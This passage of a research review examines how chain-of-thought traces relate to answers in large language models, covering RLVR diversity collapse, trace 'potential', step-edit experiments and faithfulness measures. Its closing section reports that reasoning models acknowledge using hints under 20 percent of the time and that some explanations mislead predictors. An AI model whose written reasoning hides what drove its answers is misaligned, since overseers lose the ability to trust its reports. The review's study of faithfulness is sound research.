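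Pass@k can also mislead in the other direction, because it checks final answers but not the steps. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. A base model that catches up at large k may have found some answers by luck.

Overall scores hide gains and losses on individual problems, so *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 test problems. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 problems that the base model could solve.

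Most of the gains are weak evidence of new ability, since a problem with a tiny chance of success can easily go from no correct attempts to one by luck. Only 3 of the 70 had five or more correct attempts, the level at which Chen and colleagues consider luck an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 met the same standard.

Another experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, the method can learn from a group of failures by making those wrong attempts less likely. A model can therefore learn from a problem before it ever finds a correct trace. However, eight failures don't show that the model can't solve the problem, since a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time will still fail all eight attempts about two-thirds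 of the time.

Supplied guidance can help models learn to solve problems that they do not learn to solve from rewards alone. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) took 128 problems that its base models could not solve and used a teacher to turn them into a sequence that starts near the end of a solution and gradually moves back. Reinforcement learning on these problems matched or exceeded GRPO on a set of 2,000 problems and improved AIME scores at every number of attempts up to 256.

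## How far small-model findings explain large language models

Most of the theorems and circuits so far come from models trained from random weights on one artificial task. Large language models differ from these models in at least five ways, each of which casts doubt on different conclusions.

Before a large model is fine-tuned on traces, it is pretrained on a vast amount of human text, some of which already resembles traces. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for phrases typical of model outputs that flag their own mistakes. Many matches came from forum threads in which people tried several approaches, backtracked and corrected errors. The parity proofs explain how intermediate steps make a task learnable from scratch, but in a large model much of that learning may happen during pretraining, and later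 training on traces may mostly bring out existing skills.

Large models also learn many tasks at once. Cabannes and colleagues' iteration heads formed in models that learned one procedure at a time, whereas a large model may share a circuit among tasks or use several circuits for the same task. It may also depend on its steps for some questions but not others. In that case, it does not switch from stepwise to skip-step reasoning at a single point in training.

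Real traces are written in ordinary language and contain mistakes, repetition and abandoned approaches. The best sample-complexity bounds hold only if some rule reproduces every trace exactly, which is implausible for such text. Repetition also makes edit tests harder to interpret, because when a number is changed in one sentence, a model can recover the original from another sentence that contains it.

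Developers train large models in several stages, each with its own objective. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model, went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million traces from two other models, then training on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning. A model could learn to use its reasoning steps in one stage and stop using them in the next, so results about longer training on a single dataset may not apply to large models.

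Finally, scale affects the depth argument. A model with more layers can do more computation before it writes anything, so it may be able to skip steps that a three-layer model needs.

### Which parts of a long trace help

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how much each part of a trace contributes to a correct answer. They define the potential of a partial trace as

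P(correct answer | question, trace so far).

To estimate the potential at a point in a trace, they cut the trace there, had the model write 128 continuations, and counted the correct answers. If 32 continuations succeed when started just before a sentence and 96 succeed when started just after it, that sentence has raised the potential from 25 to 75 percent. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 4 percentage points, so sampling noise can't explain such a jump.

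The researchers sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, then kept the correct responses to questions that the model did not always solve. The table shows how often the potential rose fairly steadily, rose sharply, fell sharply, or stayed near zero until a late jump.

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
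| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential, averaged over all correct traces, never falls from one token to the next. Individual traces are much less regular. In one, Qwen2.5-7B set up an optimization problem correctly, then tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound, and the potential dropped. The potential recovered when the model derived that two variables had to be equal, and again when it solved a cubic equation. The last large rise came when the model correctly did simple arithmetic that it often gets wrong.

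The paper associates sharp falls with reasoning models and late jumps, which are mostly lucky guesses, with non-reasoning models. Its results only partly support this. Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model, yet it had more than twice as many sharp falls as Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-0.6B had more late jumps than either Llama model.

In the parity trace, every step adds one bit and all the steps are about equally hard. In competition mathematics, much of the difficulty lies in a few decisions, which fits Zhang, Lu and colleagues' finding that replacing about 4 percent of tokens recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. But a step that leaves the potential unchanged may still be necessary, such as a long multiplication that the model always gets right.

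Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20 percent of the trace let them solve problems they had previously failed. This worked even when Qwen3-0.6B received text from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another developer. The result counts against the idea that traces help only through their length or layout, since the weaker model could already write long traces. However, the traces for the Qwen2.5 models were summaries that a stronger model had written after working through the problem, so the opening may have contained the main idea.

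The potential concerns only the correct answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses 50 continuations per step and can also count how many reach the model's original answer, whether right or wrong. When that answer is wrong, this count shows where it became likely.

Long traces also contain text that comes too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models typically settle on an answer well before the trace ends, often in a single step, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55 percent with a negligible loss of performance. The artificial traces in small-model studies mostly lack these extra steps.

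### Self-correction across checkpoints

DeepSeek-AI attributed reflection, in which a model reconsiders its earlier steps, to reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for it during pretraining, in 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took correct solutions, introduced errors that led to wrong answers, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue.

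On a cleaned version of GSM8K, the logarithm of training compute had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy and 0.85 with explicitly pointing out an error. When the models had to correct their own wrong solutions, the correlations were only 0.32 for accuracy and 0.75 for pointing out the error, so the ability to acknowledge a mistake grew more consistently with compute than the ability to fix it.

These results show that reflection does not require reinforcement learning, but they are weaker evidence about what causes it. Compute combines model size with the amount of text, and a model that gets better at mathematics will recover from more errors for that reason alone. The added "Wait" also prompts the model to reconsider. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that, without such a prompt, a pretrained model reflected on only about 0.6 percent of competition problems, far less often than models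 trained on reasoning traces. Later training therefore seems to make an existing behavior much more frequent. This is consistent with the small-model result that a reward increases the share of long responses only if the model already produces some.

Step-by-step accuracy is harder to follow through pretraining. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked models to track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing the new order after each one. OLMo 2 checkpoints with 1 billion parameters almost never got the steps right, even as training grew from 0.3 to 3 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's steps were all correct up to a randomly chosen point in about 3 percent of cases after 2.9 trillion tokens, and in 20 percent after the final stage of training. This increase resembles the late rise in accuracy seen in grokking, but the final stage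 also added a large amount of mathematical text, which may explain the increase.

### When large models depend on their steps

Xin then tested directly whether the models' answers depend on their written steps by replacing one written order with another valid one. A model that uses its steps should apply the remaining swaps to the substituted order and reach the resulting answer. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 did this 16 to 18 percent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest size, and 97 to 100 percent of the time at 14 billion. From 4 billion parameters upward, base and post-trained versions differed by no more than 3 percentage points, though Xin had turned off the models' longer thinking mode.

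Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their steps, even when the steps before the edit would have been correct. But following an edit also requires the model to carry out every later swap correctly. When the smallest base model failed to follow an edit, it usually wrote a different wrong sequence. It returned to the true sequence in only 4 percent of all cases, so it was probably making mistakes after the edit instead of ignoring it.

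The result for capable models is clearer. With four or more swaps, they scored 4.1 percent without written steps, about the same as the 4.2 percent expected from guessing. Since they could not work out the answer without writing steps, the small-model findings predict that they would follow the steps they wrote, and they did.

On easier tasks, a false step often did not lead other large models to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often they judged that the false step led to a wrong answer. GSM8K was the easiest set for Gemma and Llama, followed by MMLU (a test of knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

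| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The type of edit does not explain the pattern, because changing a number caused 3.9 percent of Gemma's answers to go wrong on GSM8K but 64.5 percent on a harder arithmetic task. However, scoring mistakes exaggerate the difference between datasets. Two people checked a random sample and found rates of 0, 15 and 24 percent for the three datasets.

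A model that recovers from a false step may still be using its trace. On GSM8K, the question still contains the original numbers, so the model can write a correct calculation after the false one and use that. The experiment shows that the altered step was unnecessary, but the rest of the trace may have determined the answer.

### What supervised and reward training change

Jia and Mu attribute the DeepSeek model's low rates to reinforcement learning. That model is a poor test of this explanation because DeepSeek-AI trained it on traces from R1 with supervised learning, and the comparison omits the model it started from. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) instead measured the same models before and after training with an outcome reward.

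Their measure cuts the trace after each token and forces the model to answer. It compares the probability of the final answer at each cut with its probability after the full trace, and averages the differences. A score of zero means the trace never changed that probability. A low score above zero is harder to interpret, because a model that finds the answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it also scores low.

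Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 separate tasks. The score for how much the model's answers depended on its reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. To see whether the traces had helped, they also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where the final traces had a low dependence score and another model could not easily infer the answer from them, training with traces was about 5 points less accurate than training without them. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. An outcome reward therefore seems to preserve dependence on the steps when they are useful and let it disappear when they are not, as one would expect when every route to the right answer earns the same reward.

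Supervised training on traces had a stronger effect. The researchers chose eight tasks with scores near zero and, before applying the reward, fine-tuned the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out. With no examples, dependence fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reward training, but with 64 examples it rose to about 0.4. Final accuracy was about 30 percent with no examples and between 50 and 63 percent with larger sets. Tsilivis and colleagues had found in their parity experiments that a few demonstrations can make a reward much more effective, and this result extends that finding to a pretrained model.

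Directly rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning trace has produced mixed results. Yu and colleagues added their measure of dependence to the reward, and the measure rose without a loss of accuracy. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a similar reward brought no measurable improvement, possibly because a model can earn such a reward by depending on the presence of a trace, whatever its content. Results also varied more between training runs than between rewards, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a reward works. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewards for faithfulness and correctness can cancel each other out.

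Other studies use "faithfulness" for different properties, so their numbers are not comparable. In *FaithRL* (2026), rewarding individual steps raised the share of steps judged faithful from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, while ordinary outcome rewards made little difference. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. For OLMo 3, this measure stayed flat or fell during pretraining and then generally rose. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, explanations eventually removed 34 percent of prediction errors. Neither result shows whether the answers depended on the traces.

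### Which findings carry over

In the table, "confirmed" means that an experiment on pretrained language models could have contradicted the small-model finding but did not. "Consistent" means that the expected pattern appears but has other plausible causes.

| Finding from small models | Status in large models |
|---|---|
| Answers follow the steps when the direct route is too hard | Confirmed for models of up to 14 billion parameters |
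| Training on outcome rewards needs some easier problems | Confirmed for two models of about 3 billion parameters |
| A few demonstrations make a reward more effective | Confirmed on selected tasks |
| Steps supply computation that one pass lacks | Consistent |
| Traces make attention more concentrated | Consistent |
| Accuracy falls on problems longer than those in training | Consistent |
| Models abandon their steps once errors in the traces pass a threshold | Apparently untested |
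| Gradient descent builds a reusable circuit for each step | Apparently untested during large-scale pretraining |
| A minimum amount of step data makes long runs stable | Apparently untested |

The box experiment is only consistent with the added-computation explanation, because it does not isolate depth. The theorems about permutations apply to five or more objects. With four, a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can handle any number of swaps, so the models may have had enough layers and never learned to use them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides broader evidence by measuring the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without writing steps. That length has been doubling only about half as often as in an earlier estimate for software tasks with written steps, and the researchers say that most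 gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. However, the two estimates use different tasks, and written reasoning could help for reasons other than serial depth.

The evidence on attention comes from the GSM8K comparison described earlier, which did not control for text length or other mathematical training.

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) cites work in which performance fell sharply once problems needed more steps than those in training. The box experiment shows a milder version. The examples in Xin's prompt had at most four swaps, and on problems with 24, Qwen3-14B was almost perfect after post-training while Llama-3.1-8B scored 42 percent. An error rate of about 3.5 percent per swap would be enough to produce Llama's score, so the model could have learned the right rule and applied it unreliably. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar problems either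 model saw in training, so we can't say at what length the problems become longer than those it was trained on.

Researchers could test the error threshold with existing methods. Li, Cao and colleagues have already fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on traces with different proportions of wrong digits, but they measured accuracy. Editing the traces that the resulting models generate would show whether the models stop using their steps as errors in the training traces become more common.

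### Explaining the benefit and explaining an answer

Even a confirmed account of how training with steps raises average accuracy would not explain how a particular trace relates to its answer. Deng and colleagues' multiplication models needed written steps to learn the task but then answered without writing any, so steps can be essential to training without playing any part in an answer.

Experimenters can also make the reverse mistake, because an answer can depend on a trace without depending on its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model given a finished trace may mainly copy a statement such as "the answer is 12". If so, changing that statement will change the answer, while changing the calculation before it may have little effect. An experimenter who changes both at once can't tell which change affected the answer.

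A trace can also leave out an outside influence. Jia and Mu cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as finding that reasoning models acknowledge using a hint less than 20 percent of the time. A model that doesn't acknowledge a hint may still depend on every step it writes, because the hint can influence which steps it writes.

A model's explanations contain some information about its individual decisions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found that explanations reduced another model's errors in predicting those decisions by 11 to 37 percent. In the Qwen3 models, short explanations written for the user helped more than the reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictor models into the wrong prediction, and a reader who sees only one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of these.
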